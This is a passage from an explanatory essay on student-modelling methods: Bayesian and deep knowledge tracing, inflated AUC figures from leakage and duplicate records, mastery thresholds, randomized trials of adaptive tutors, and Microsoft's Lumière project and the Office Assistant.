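
### A knowledge state without names

BKT's estimate of 0.68 for Ana is meant as the probability that she knows a particular rule. None of the 200 numbers in the network's hidden state has such a meaning. Swapping any two units, together with all their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. So even unlimited data could not determine which unit stands for fractions, and perhaps no single unit does. In their survey, Liu, Shen and colleagues list as a weakness of DKT that one cannot read a student's level of mastery from the hidden state.

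Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, offer a partial interpretation of the network's hidden state. In a multidimensional item response theory model, a student has several abilities, each exercise draws on them in different proportions, and a logistic curve turns the weighted sum into the probability of a right answer. The network's prediction step has the same form, with the hidden state in place of the abilities. The interpretation is only partial because nobody has said what abilities the hidden state represents.

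People use the network's predictions as estimates of what a student knows. If it gives Ana an 80% chance of answering a fractions exercise correctly, they take that as her level in fractions. But training scores only the prediction for the exercise the student did next. If Ana did fractions next, the prediction for decimals had no effect on the score, however odd it was. In *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that DKT is quite accurate on recorded answers but often gives inconsistent predictions for skills when a tutor uses it live, and they suspect that the training objective is the cause.

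Piech and colleagues also used the trained network as a simulated student. They gave it 30 exercises in various orders and took its average predicted accuracy afterwards as a measure of what the student knew. Grouping exercises by type led to much higher predicted accuracy than mixing them. In the Florida trial described earlier, students with mixed practice did much better on a later test. The material was different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but predicted accuracy at the end of a practice session doesn't measure what students retain.

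### Where the gain came from

Piech and colleagues tested the network on three sets of answers. The "exercise average" is the AUC from using each exercise's overall success rate as the prediction for every student.

| Data | Answers | Exercise average | BKT | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan Academy | 1.4 million | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| ASSISTments | 526,000 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
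| Simulated students | 200,000 | | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Khajah and colleagues asked which patterns the network could exploit and BKT could not. They proposed four:

- Recent answers are a better guide than old ones, for instance because a student's attention drifts.
- The order in which students practise different skills affects how well they learn them.
- Some skills are closely related, so success with one predicts success with another.
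- Some students do better at everything. On ASSISTments, a student's accuracy on the skills she had practised so far had a correlation of 0.39 with her accuracy on the next one.

They then added three features to BKT, all of which other papers had already proposed. The first was a forgetting rate that applies after every exercise, including those on other skills. If the rate is 0.05, a student has a 5% chance of forgetting a skill between two consecutive exercises on it, and a 14% chance if two exercises on other skills come in between. The second was an ability parameter for each student, with higher ability lowering her slip rates and raising her guess rates. The third was a procedure that regroups exercises into skills when this improves the fit.

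The Khan Academy records were not public, and Khajah and colleagues could not get permission to use them. They used two other datasets instead, one from 333 college students studying engineering statics and one from 182 middle-school students learning Spanish.

| Data | BKT with all three features | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Engineering statics | 0.75 | 0.76 |
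| Spanish | 0.846 | 0.836 |

On average, deep knowledge tracing and extended Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) predicted about equally well. On ASSISTments, the original gap in AUC was 0.19. Khajah and colleagues ran standard BKT themselves and got 0.73, not 0.67. Adding a forgetting rate raised BKT to 0.83, which left a gap of 0.03.

They were not certain why their score for standard BKT was higher than the published one, but they got a figure close to 0.67 when they calculated the AUC separately for each skill and averaged the results. The best earlier result on this dataset, 0.69, was also averaged this way, while the DKT code pooled all the answers and calculated one AUC.

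For example, suppose students answer ten questions on an easy skill and get eight right, then answer ten on a hard skill and get two right. A model predicts 0.8 for every answer on the easy skill and 0.2 for every answer on the hard one. Because its predictions don't vary within a skill, it cannot rank a right answer above a wrong one there. Its AUC is therefore 0.5 for each skill, and so is the average.

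Pooling gives 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which make 100 pairs. In 64 pairs, the right answer is on the easy skill and the wrong one is on the hard skill, so the model ranks them correctly. In 32 pairs, both answers are on the same skill, and each of these ties counts as half. The model ranks the last four pairs incorrectly. The pooled AUC is therefore (64 + 16) ÷ 100 = 0.80, even though the model cannot distinguish between students.

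Averaging also gives a skill with a dozen answers the same weight as one with thousands, so a few rare skills can lower the figure. Either method is legitimate if applied to both models. For a tutor deciding which students can stop practising fractions, the figure within each skill is more relevant.

The forgetting rate needs the same caution as the one fitted to the Junyi records. It improved prediction on ASSISTments because it made BKT respond more strongly to a student's latest answers, which Khajah and colleagues describe as capturing recency. They also call the parameters of their extended model "psychologically meaningful", but an improvement in AUC cannot establish that. A student who makes several errors in a row may be tired or distracted, and the model would treat those errors as forgetting.

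Khajah and colleagues also labelled the ASSISTments answers by individual exercise instead of by skill and let BKT find its own skills, and it reached 0.90. This doesn't show that BKT predicts better than the network, because the network wasn't given those labels. Khajah and colleagues said they would not be surprised if the network did equally well with them.

### When the records contain the answer

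Also in 2016, Xiong and colleagues found duplicated records in the ASSISTments file. If the same answer appears twice in a row, a model can predict the second copy perfectly by repeating the first. For example, if a model correctly predicts 75% of the original answers and one row in five is a copy of the row before, its accuracy on the whole file could be 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100%, or 80%.

Duplicates in the data most benefit a model that responds strongly to the latest answer. This applies to the network and probably also to BKT with forgetting, because Khajah and colleagues used the same training and test data as Piech and colleagues. Part of the improvement that Khajah and colleagues attributed to forgetting may therefore have come from duplicates. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* cites Xiong and colleagues' finding that the network's lead over BKT was smaller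 than first reported, and calls the results of this period contradictory.

Removing exact duplicates does not solve the whole problem, because many questions require more than one skill. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings*, give the example of 4 − 2 + 3, which requires both subtraction and addition. Suppose a student gets it wrong. Many programs then proceed as follows:

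1. They replace the one answer with two rows, "subtraction, wrong" and "addition, wrong". A platform has far fewer skills than questions, so this gives the network more data for each label.
2. The network predicts the subtraction row from the student's earlier answers. This is a fair test.
3. The network receives the result of that row, "wrong", as part of the student's history.
4. The network predicts the addition row. The two rows record the same answer, so it only has to repeat what it has just received.

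In a real lesson, the tutor must make its prediction before the student answers, so the third step could not happen. Researchers call this label leakage. The network can learn which rows belong together from the skills that tend to follow one another. If the next row has a 90% chance of belonging to the same question, repeating the last result will be right at least 90% of the time. Standard BKT avoids this problem because it keeps a separate record for each skill.

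Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *PYKT*, measured the effect. They had noticed that published AUCs for the same model on the same data ranged from 0.709 to 0.86. They built a software library that runs ten neural models under the same conditions, and scored each one with and without the leak. In the version without it, the model predicts all the skills of a question before it receives the answer. The results for DKT were:

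| Data | Skills per question | AUC with leak | AUC without leak | Inflation of AUC | Inflation of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 1.20 | 0.826 | 0.742 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| Algebra 2005 | 1.36 | 0.922 | 0.815 | 0.107 | 0.082 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006 | 1.01 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| NIPS34 | 1.01 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

Averaged over the models, the leak raised the AUC by 0.084 on ASSISTments 2009 and by 0.131 on Algebra 2005. It raised the AUC by only about 0.001 and 0.005 on the other two datasets, because almost every question in them requires a single skill and so little can leak.

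The leak can also hide large differences between models. On Algebra 2005, all ten models had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.94 with the leak and between 0.67 and 0.82 without it. SAINT, the model with the lowest AUC without the leak, had gained 0.24 from it.

When Liu, Chen and colleagues scored whole questions instead of skills, DKT had an AUC of 0.754 on ASSISTments 2009, far below the 0.86 reported in 2015. They did not test BKT, so their results don't show how much of DKT's original advantage over BKT remains. But in the comparison of mastery thresholds by Meng and colleagues, a neural network still did much better than standard BKT on ASSISTments data.

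### Masking the repeated answer

Training with the leak harms a model's predictions even when the test is fair. Badran and Preisach (2024) showed this in *KTbench* by giving every skill in ASSISTments 2009 a second, redundant label. The students, questions and answers stayed the same, so a good model should have done as well as before. They tested DKT and AKT, a later model that weighs each of a student's earlier answers by its relevance to the current question. All the AUCs below come from tests without the leak.

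| Model | Original labels | Every label doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DKT | 0.697 | 0.633 |
| DKT with masking | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| AKT | 0.737 | 0.646 |
| AKT with masking | 0.754 | 0.757 |

When labels were duplicated across rows, the unmodified models learned to copy the previous row's label. This raises a model's score if the test leaves that label visible, but lowers it if the test withholds the label, as it should.

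Masking is a small change to the data. For 4 − 2 + 3, the rows become "subtraction, hidden" and "addition, wrong". Only the last row for each question shows the result, so the network never receives the answer while it is still predicting it. Training and testing use the same rows. Masking also avoids another problem. The fair test is slow, so researchers had often used the leaky test to choose between versions of a model during training, and could end up choosing the version that was best at copying.

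The gains were largest on records from the language-learning app Duolingo, where Badran and Preisach split words into parts and each item had 2.7 "skills" on average. Masking raised DKT's AUC there from 0.654 to 0.884. Stopping the leak may not account for all of this gain, because the hidden rows also show which skills belong to the same question, information DKT did not have before.

In 2025, Badran and Preisach compared masking with other remedies. One averages the labels of a question's skills into a single input. Another replaces the hidden answer with the network's own prediction, which allows errors to accumulate. Masking did best on most of the datasets. Badran and Preisach also gave the models a count of the questions since the student last met the same skill, which improved many of the scores further. They think this helps on Duolingo because people forget vocabulary. That is plausible,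 although the count is in questions, not days.

### What remains in dispute

Researchers have published many neural models since the first, DKT, in 2015, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that most could not beat it under equal conditions. The main exception was AKT, whose AUC was 0.03 higher than DKT's on ASSISTments 2009. On programming exercises from a Chinese university's practice site, none of the ten models they tested had an AUC above 0.63.

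A more recent comparison gives a similar picture. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, ran a range of neural models on three datasets:

| Data | DKT | Best later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIPS34 | 0.766 | 0.801 (simpleKT) |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.809 | 0.828 (AKT) |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.727 | 0.728 (DKT+) |

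The right-hand column leaves out the original version of a model called ATKT, which scored highest on two of the three sets, with 0.807 on ASSISTments 2015. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found that its code used later answers to predict the current one. Jiang and colleagues also list a corrected version, which scored 0.721 on ASSISTments 2015.

Such small differences might mean that the models already predict answers nearly as well as possible. Jiang and colleagues tested this by checking which answers the better models predict more accurately. They first used a simple statistical method to estimate how predictable each answer was from the student's history and the question. They expressed this as entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

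The method can detect patterns that a student's average score doesn't show. Jiang and colleagues simulated two kinds of students, both right about half the time. One kind answered at random, while the other repeated the previous result 95% of the time. The method predicted 50% of the answers correctly for the first kind and 94.5% for the second.

On real data, adding a neural network to the simple method improved accuracy more for the least predictable answers than for the most predictable. The least predictable answers are those to which the simple method gave a chance of success between about 24% and 76%. They make up three quarters of NIPS34 and more than half of Algebra 2005. In NIPS34, accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points for the least predictable answers and 0.3 points for the most predictable. In Algebra 2005, the gains were 2.8 points and about zero, respectively.

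The hard cases are therefore not pure noise, and a better model could still learn something from these datasets. It is unclear how much, because the entropy figures depend on the simple method and don't show the limit of what is possible. Jiang and colleagues also warn about questions that stay unpredictable whatever the student's history, perhaps because of guessing or ambiguous wording. An apparent gain on those questions may not be stable.

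This supports one argument for flexible models, that they find regularities nobody has thought to look for. Khajah and colleagues make this case well, despite their criticism. To bring BKT level with the network, they had to study BKT's weaknesses and find a remedy for each. The remedy that mattered depended on the data: allowing for forgetting in ASSISTments, regrouping skills for the simulated students, and allowing for individual ability in engineering statics. The designer of a new course would not know in advance which remedy to choose, while the same network did well on all four datasets without such analysis.

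The network may also help define skills, a problem that had misled the designers of the algebra tutor. Piech and colleagues gave it simulated answers to 50 exercises without saying which of five concepts each exercise required. They measured how much a right answer on one exercise raised the prediction for another, and the resulting groups of exercises matched the five concepts exactly. The network had even linked the fifth exercise to the 22nd, the next one on the same concept.

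That was an easy case, because each exercise required only one concept. Piech and colleagues drew a similar map of the real Khan Academy exercises and found it convincing, but they had no correct answer to compare it with. BKT with regrouped skills had a higher AUC than the network on the simulated data, and it produces an explicit list of which exercises belong together. Khajah and colleagues note that extracting such a list from the network is difficult and gives only an approximation.

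Flexibility may also have a drawback that most of these tests cannot detect. Liu, Chen and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the students for testing, which is common practice. The test students therefore used the same software in the same period as the students in the training data. A school would fit the model to past students and use it on future ones, after the questions, the software or the mix of students may have changed. Some of the patterns a network learns could be peculiar to one school year, such as the order in which the platform set its exercises. To find out whether the network's predictions get worse faster than BKT's, researchers have to train both models on one year's records and test them on later years.

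## Does a better estimate of knowledge lead to better teaching?

Neural networks predict students' answers better than standard BKT does, even if the gain is smaller than it first appeared. Whether students would learn more from a tutor that used one is a separate matter. People who say that better student models improve teaching may mean any of three things, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment that would test it |
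| --- | --- |
| The tutor helps | Some students get the tutor and others get their usual lessons |
| Adapting to the student helps | Everyone gets the tutor, but it adapts to only some of them |
| A more accurate estimate of knowledge helps more | Everyone gets the adaptive tutor, but some get a more accurate student model |

Each experiment should assign students to conditions at random and use a final test from outside the tutor. The evidence that some tutors help students is fairly good, and the evidence that adapting to the student helps is mixed. There is almost no evidence on whether more accurate estimates of their knowledge help.

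### The trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a large trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a program from the same family as the Pittsburgh tutors. The researchers matched schools within each state into pairs or triples, then randomly chose which would use the program. The trial covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools, each for two years. John Pane and colleagues published the main results in 2014, and *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Sales and Pane, 2017) describes the design. The table shows the program's effect on an algebra test in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

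| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High schools | −0.10 ± 0.2 | 0.22 ± 0.2 |
| Middle schools | −0.03 ± 0.2 | 0.19 ± 0.3 |

Only the second-year result in high schools is distinguishable from zero. The US Institute of Education Sciences equates it with moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

This is good evidence that the program can help, but it can't show that the knowledge estimates contributed. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's review of *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), students spent two days a week on the software and three in lessons with a teacher, which included group work. The schools also got new textbook materials, and their teachers got four days of training. The other schools kept their existing algebra courses. The trial would have had the same result if all of the benefit had come from the lessons and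 hints.

Sales and Pane looked for indirect evidence in the software's records. As in the earlier tutors, a student who reached the maximum number of problems in a section moved on without mastering it. If the program worked mainly by keeping students on a topic until they mastered it, those who often moved on without mastery should have gained less.

Students in the comparison schools never used the software, so nobody could observe how often they would have mastered a section. Sales and Pane estimated this from their earlier test scores and other background data, using the relationship between those data and mastery among students who did use the software. Random assignment justifies this step because it makes the two groups alike on average.

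The analysis covered 5,308 high-school students from the second year. Those who used the software mastered 82% of the sections in the analysis, compared with 18% at the Pittsburgh school in 1999–2000. Students who were more likely to master sections seemed to gain less from the program. The estimated effect was 0.083 standard deviations smaller for students at the 75th percentile of this tendency than for those at the 25th, but the 95% interval ran from 0.212 smaller to 0.045 larger, so the true difference may be zero. Students who rarely mastered sections also started out weaker, and may have gained more from other parts of the program.

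Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) found that students often moved on without mastery and worked through units out of order. Both were much more common in the second year, when the program's effect was larger. The mastery rule may still have helped, but there is no sign here that the benefit depended on following it.

### Adaptive teaching against simpler sequences

To test adaptivity, researchers give all students the same materials and vary only how the program chooses the next activity. Many have used reinforcement learning, fitting a model of learning to student data and then computing the policy that should work best if the model is right. By December 2018, researchers had published about 40 experiments comparing these policies with simpler baselines, such as a random order or an expert's sequence.

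| Result | Experiments |
| --- | --- |
| The learned policy beat every baseline | 21 |
| It beat some baselines but not others | 4 |
| It helped only weaker students | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| A baseline beat the learned policy | 1 |

The learned policies did best at teaching vocabulary and other sets of independent facts, where they won in 11 of 14 experiments. Psychologists have good models of how people forget such facts, and spacing out reviews is well known to help. Most of the policies that failed here came from a model that ignored forgetting. When the program had to order topics that build on one another, as in most mathematics courses, no learned policy beat every baseline.

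Weak baselines explain some of the benefits. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for at least some students, 17 compared the policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that nobody had shown to work well. Only 6 of the 17 experiments that found no clear benefit used only these weak baselines. Policies also succeeded less often in classrooms than in laboratories, with a significant overall benefit in only 3 of 15 classroom experiments.

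Researchers seldom compare a teaching policy with letting students choose for themselves. Atkinson did this in 1972 with German vocabulary. Students who chose their own words did 53% better than those who got words at random, and students whose words were chosen by a policy computed from a model did 108% better. The students' own judgement achieved about half the model's gain over random selection.

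A model can also overestimate how much its own policy will help. In several of the experiments that found no difference, researchers had first tested the policy on simulated students who learned as the model assumed. The simulations predicted a benefit that real students did not get.

The scheduler in *Reinforcement learning for the adaptive scheduling of educational activities* learns which activities to assign without estimating named skills or using labels for the skills each activity requires. It compared favourably with two baselines when the researchers considered learning gains, number of assignments and dropout together. So if adapting helps, it need not be because the program has a good estimate of what the student knows.

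### Trials of AI tutors in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent test of adaptivity is by Chung, Zhang and colleagues (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels.

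BKT would not have worked here because students could resubmit a program until it ran correctly. Everyone was right in the end, and typing errors made almost everyone's first submission wrong. The researchers therefore had a language model read each student's submissions and count the serious attempts, leaving out changes such as corrected typos. The algorithm used these counts to estimate each student's starting level, speed of learning and the highest level they would reach in each module. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and chose the first problem from the best one.

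On a written exam without digital devices, the 770 students in the analysis did 0.15 standard deviations better with adaptive problems than with the fixed order. The standard error was 0.07, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice this estimate. A gain of 0.15 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.22, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

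The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group's problems were harder on average. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the harder problems, which a fixed sequence could also provide. Chung and colleagues doubt this, because in a pilot with randomly assigned difficulty, harder problems seemed to help only students with prior experience. That analysis had only 28 students, so it is weak evidence. A third group with a fixed but harder sequence would have directly tested whether difficulty explained some of the benefit.

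Their analysis suggests that the benefit came almost entirely through engagement, since students with adaptive problems spent more time and made more attempts. Engagement was not randomly assigned, so they don't treat this as proof of cause. If the analysis is right, the algorithm helped by keeping students working, and it is unclear how accurate its estimates had to be to do that. Chung and colleagues report simulations in which the language model's counts improved the algorithm, but they did not test a version without those counts on students.

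*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports another trial, which tested the tutor as a whole. Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi worked with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Some students chatted with a human tutor, and others got messages that an AI model drafted and a human tutor checked. The second group did at least as well on every measure of learning. The design doesn't separate the effect of the model's inferences about what a student knew from the effects of its explanations and the tutors' corrections.

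None of these trials compares two student models within the same adaptive tutor. The Taipei trial isolates the effect of problem order. Chung and colleagues also surveyed earlier experiments on adaptive sequencing and found that most changed several things at once or used weak baselines.

### Counting right answers instead

If accurate estimates matter, BKT should make better decisions than a rule that counts right answers. *Defining Mastery* (Kelly, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compared the two on data from ASSISTments. The first comparison covered 287 students who had got their first three questions right. A three-in-a-row rule would pass all of them, and 90% got the next question right. BKT with a threshold of 0.95 would have held back 32 of them, but 27 of those 32 also got the next question right. Of the students BKT would have passed, 91% got it right, so the extra caution gained almost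 nothing.

They then randomly assigned 74 other students to practise until they got either three or five answers right in a row. Afterwards, all of these students answered a transfer question, which tests whether students can use a skill in a new way. The researchers also calculated which students BKT would have passed.

| Rule | Students | Passed | Of those who passed, right on the transfer question |
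| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three in a row | 37 | 33 | 52% |
| Five in a row | 37 | 23 | 70% |
| BKT at 0.95 | 74 | 60 | 52% |

Five in a row did best at picking out students who would succeed, although with so few students the difference could be chance. It is less clear that the extra practice taught them anything. Including students who never reached the target, 19 of 37 in the stricter group got the transfer question right, compared with 17 of 37 in the other group. The experiment is therefore more informative about detecting mastery than about producing it. It also did not use BKT to decide how much anyone practised.

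Pelánek and Řihák (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of Mastery Learning Criteria*, found that the choice of student model matters less than where the threshold is and what data the decision uses. They favour a simple running average, which Pelánek describes further in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × answer

Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and the student passes when the score reaches a threshold. If α is 0.9, an error lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.72, whereas a rule that requires several right answers in a row would reset the count to zero. In simulations where students had many degrees of knowledge, the average could be tuned to make nearly the same decisions as a much more complex model, often with a correlation above 0.9. The right value of α depended on how fast students learned, so choosing it still requires some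 knowledge of the students.

Simple rules also work in large programs. The learning program ALEKS keeps a score for each topic. A right answer adds one point, or two if it directly follows another right answer, and a wrong answer takes one away. Under its stricter standard, a student needs five points to pass a new topic, so three right answers in a row are enough. Meng and colleagues cite a randomised study in which a stricter rule on ALEKS modestly improved how much students remembered, though the effect varied between students and subjects. This is evidence about the effect of how much students practise, not of how accurately the program estimates their knowledge.

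The benefit of a higher mastery threshold is easy to overestimate without random assignment. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues) studied 543 students who used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Students who finished a lesson with a BKT estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. After the researchers allowed for differences between students and problems, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to 4. Rori did not make anyone practice more before moving on, so even the smaller gap doesn't show what a higher threshold would do.

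### Similar AUC, different amounts of practice

Two student models can predict answers about equally well and still give students very different amounts of practice. On ASSISTments data, Meng and colleagues found an AUC of 0.709 for PFA, a logistic model that counts a student's past right and wrong answers on each skill, and 0.713 for SAINT, a neural network. If students advanced once a model's prediction reached 0.80, they would have advanced in 33% of cases under PFA and 7% under SAINT. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of a model's predictions, while reaching a threshold depends on their size.

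Small choices in the software matter too. Meng and colleagues smoothed the neural networks' predictions, but not PFA's, to reduce the effect of single answers. At each step, the smoothed value is 0.3 times the new prediction plus 0.7 times the old smoothed value. If the network's prediction jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 and stays there, the smoothed value rises to 0.69, 0.75, 0.797 and then 0.83, so the student needs four answers instead of one to pass 0.80. This smoothing may explain some of the difference between PFA and SAINT.

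The lower pass rate is not necessarily worse, since some of the students who would have advanced under PFA may have needed more practice. The AUC and the records don't show whether they did. The choice also affects some students more than others. In the most unequal case, students with strong earlier results would have advanced 3.26 times as often as students with weak ones.

In *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (2025), teachers used estimates from different models to choose tasks for simulated students. The students reached mastery after a median of 8 tasks when teachers saw estimates from BKT and 7 when they saw estimates from DKT, a neural network. The researchers had expected the opposite because BKT is easier to interpret. Teachers using BKT also stopped too early in 16% of the simulations, compared with 3% for DKT. The comparison comes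 close to varying only the student model, but teachers saw more information with BKT. The difference in speed was also barely significant, and the students were not real.

### When a rough estimate is enough

A tutor with few possible actions arguably doesn't need an accurate estimate of a student's knowledge. If its choices are to set another exercise or move on, it only has to determine whether that knowledge is above a threshold.

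A short calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose an unnecessary exercise costs a student who knows the skill 1 unit of time, and moving on too early costs a student who doesn't know it 4 units later. Write p for the probability that a student knows the skill, given everything the records reveal. Another exercise then has an expected cost of p, and moving on has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − p), so moving on is better when p is above 0.8. If students' values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the tutor moves students on above some cutoff t, the average cost per student is:

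t² ÷ 2 + 2 × (1 − t)²

| Information about each student | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| None, so everyone practises | 0.50 |
| The exact value of p | 0.40 |
| Only whether p is above 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Only whether p is above 0.6 | 0.50 |
| An estimate that is 0.1 too high for half the students and 0.1 too low for the rest | 0.425 |
| An estimate that is 0.2 too high for half the students and 0.2 too low for the rest | 0.50 |
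| An estimate that is 0.4 too high for everyone | 0.80 |

A yes-or-no judgement is as useful as the exact probability if its threshold is in the right place, but useless here if the threshold is 0.6. This fits Pelánek and Řihák's finding that the threshold matters more than the model. Errors of 0.1 still leave three quarters of the benefit, because they change the decision only for students near the threshold, for whom the two actions are about equally good. But an estimate that is far too high for everyone is worse than having no estimate, and the simulations with gradual learners showed that a misspecified BKT model can pass students much too early.

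The reply also fails when the tutor has more ways to respond. Suppose students who can't add fractions have one of four equally common misconceptions, and each needs a different explanation. A tutor that can tell only that a student lacks the skill will pick the right explanation 25% of the time. A better model that identifies the misconception in 70% of cases raises that to 70%. But the better model makes no difference if the tutor can only set another exercise. Accuracy may therefore have mattered little in tutors that choose only between more practice and moving on, and could matter more in a chatbot that can explain the same idea in many ways.

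Testing this would take a large trial. Suppose a more accurate student model added 0.05 standard deviations, a third of the gain in Taipei. Researchers would need about 12,500 students to have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual level of significance. They would need fewer if they adjusted for earlier test scores. Few schools could supply enough students, but an online platform such as Rori, which has had more than 63,000 users, could.

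## Software that guesses what its user is trying to do

A tutoring program sets the exercises, so its designers know what the student is trying to do and only have to estimate whether she can do it. But someone who opens a spreadsheet could be trying to do any of thousands of things. In 1993, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research began the Lumière project, which used people's actions in Excel to infer what they were trying to do and whether they would welcome help. Some of this work was released in 1997 in the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was Clippy, an animated paperclip. Clippy became notorious for interrupting people, but the rules that made it interrupt did not come from Lumière.

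### Human experts in the assistant's place

In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) first tested whether people could guess what a user was trying to do. They gave spreadsheet tasks to users with varying experience of Excel and told them that an experimental help system would track their work and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see each user's screen but did not know what the tasks were.

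The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but with difficulty, and they were usually unsure both of the goal and of whether particular help was worth offering. Bad advice was harmful because users took the suggestions seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. When a suggestion was wrong, users often tried the feature it described. The expert took this as confirmation of the guess and sent more advice along the same lines.

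Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that a user wants to make a chart, and sends her advice about charts. She then opens the chart menu. If 90% of users who want a chart would do this, and 10% of users who don't, the probability that she wants one rises to 86%. But if the advice leads 60% of users who don't want a chart to open the menu, the probability is only 50%. Software that infers goals from actions will make the same overestimate unless its model includes the effect of its own advice.

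With practice, the experts gave advice more cautiously, broke it into small steps, and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Horvitz and colleagues report no figures for how often bad advice misled anyone.

### From pauses and menu searches to a probability

The studies also suggested which actions to use as evidence. Users who needed help tended to search through several menus, pause after a burst of activity, undo what they had just done, or close a dialog box soon after opening it. None of these signs is conclusive. A user may pause because the phone rang, and she may undo an action because she chose the wrong command or because she changed her goal.

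Lumière combined the signs in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. The network separated a user's goals (the tasks she is working on) from her needs (the information or automated actions that would save her time or effort).

Suppose a user would welcome help at 10% of moments. She pauses at 60% of those moments and at 20% of the others. A pause then raises the probability that she would welcome help from 0.10 to 0.25. If she has also just searched several menus, which happens at 50% of the moments when she would welcome help and 5% of the others, the probability rises to 0.77.

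BKT software estimates such rates from students' records. In Lumière, experts set them by judgement, and learning them from records of use was still work in progress in 1998. This avoided the strange values that fitting can produce, but it also left the experts' values unchecked against what users did.

Goals also change faster than knowledge. A student who has learned a skill usually keeps it for a while, but a spreadsheet user may finish a chart and start on a formula within a minute. Lumière therefore gave some kinds of evidence a half-life, measured in user actions, so that an old menu search counted for less than a recent one.

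The prototype for Excel covered about 40 problems a user might have. It offered help without being asked when the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold, which she could change with a slider in the help window. If she ignored the window, it closed after a short apology. The system then held back further offers until its best guesses changed.

### What reached Office 97

The version that Microsoft sold covered many more goals but used much less evidence about each user:

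| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office 97 Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals covered | About 40 problems | Up to thousands in each program |
| User's skill | Estimated and stored between sessions | Not considered |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns over time, such as a menu search followed by a pause | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with the evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
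| Help on request | From the Bayesian model | From the Bayesian model |
| Help without a request | When the probability of need passed the user's threshold | From a separate set of simple rules |

A post on a Microsoft site, *More about learning from the past*, gives an example of help on request. If a user chose Print, cancelled, chose Print again and then clicked the Assistant, it would suggest help with printing.

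According to Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* web page, the Office team added the rules to bring the character forward with tips. The researchers had worried that this would distract people. They hoped later versions would use the Bayesian model to decide when to interrupt, and would use windows that users did not have to dismiss.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, gives the Office team's side in *Hardcore Software*, his history of those years. He says the real mistake was triggering the Assistant when someone started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. The Assistant then displayed a message saying that the user seemed to be writing a letter. If the user accepted its help, Word opened a complicated series of dialog boxes, and people never used most of the options in them.

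Someone who types "Dear" and a name is almost certainly writing a letter, so the software's inference was sound. The problem was the interruption. The prompt broke people's concentration to point out what they were doing, and most people can write a letter without help.

Sinofsky also says that inference failed because Office had too many commands for the artificial intelligence of the time to work out what help to offer, and when. But the Bayesian model in Office 97 ran only when the user asked for help, so a bad guess usually meant only that the user saw some irrelevant topics. Neither Sinofsky nor Horvitz reports how often the guesses were right.

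Reactions to the Assistant were more mixed than its reputation suggests. Kennedy (2004), a lawyer and blogger who defended the paperclip, quotes Chris Pratley, a manager at Microsoft, as saying that about half of users liked it. Many of the rest strongly disliked it, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 (Fortune, 2016). Pratley had heard that the researchers thought the idea was sound but the implementation was flawed, while many people in the Office group believed that even an ideal implementation would have failed. The Assistant's history doesn't show which view was right, because Office 97 left out Lumière's method for deciding when to interrupt.

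### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a general rule for that decision. His example was LookOut, a program that analysed each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule an appointment. LookOut could fill in an appointment in her calendar, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

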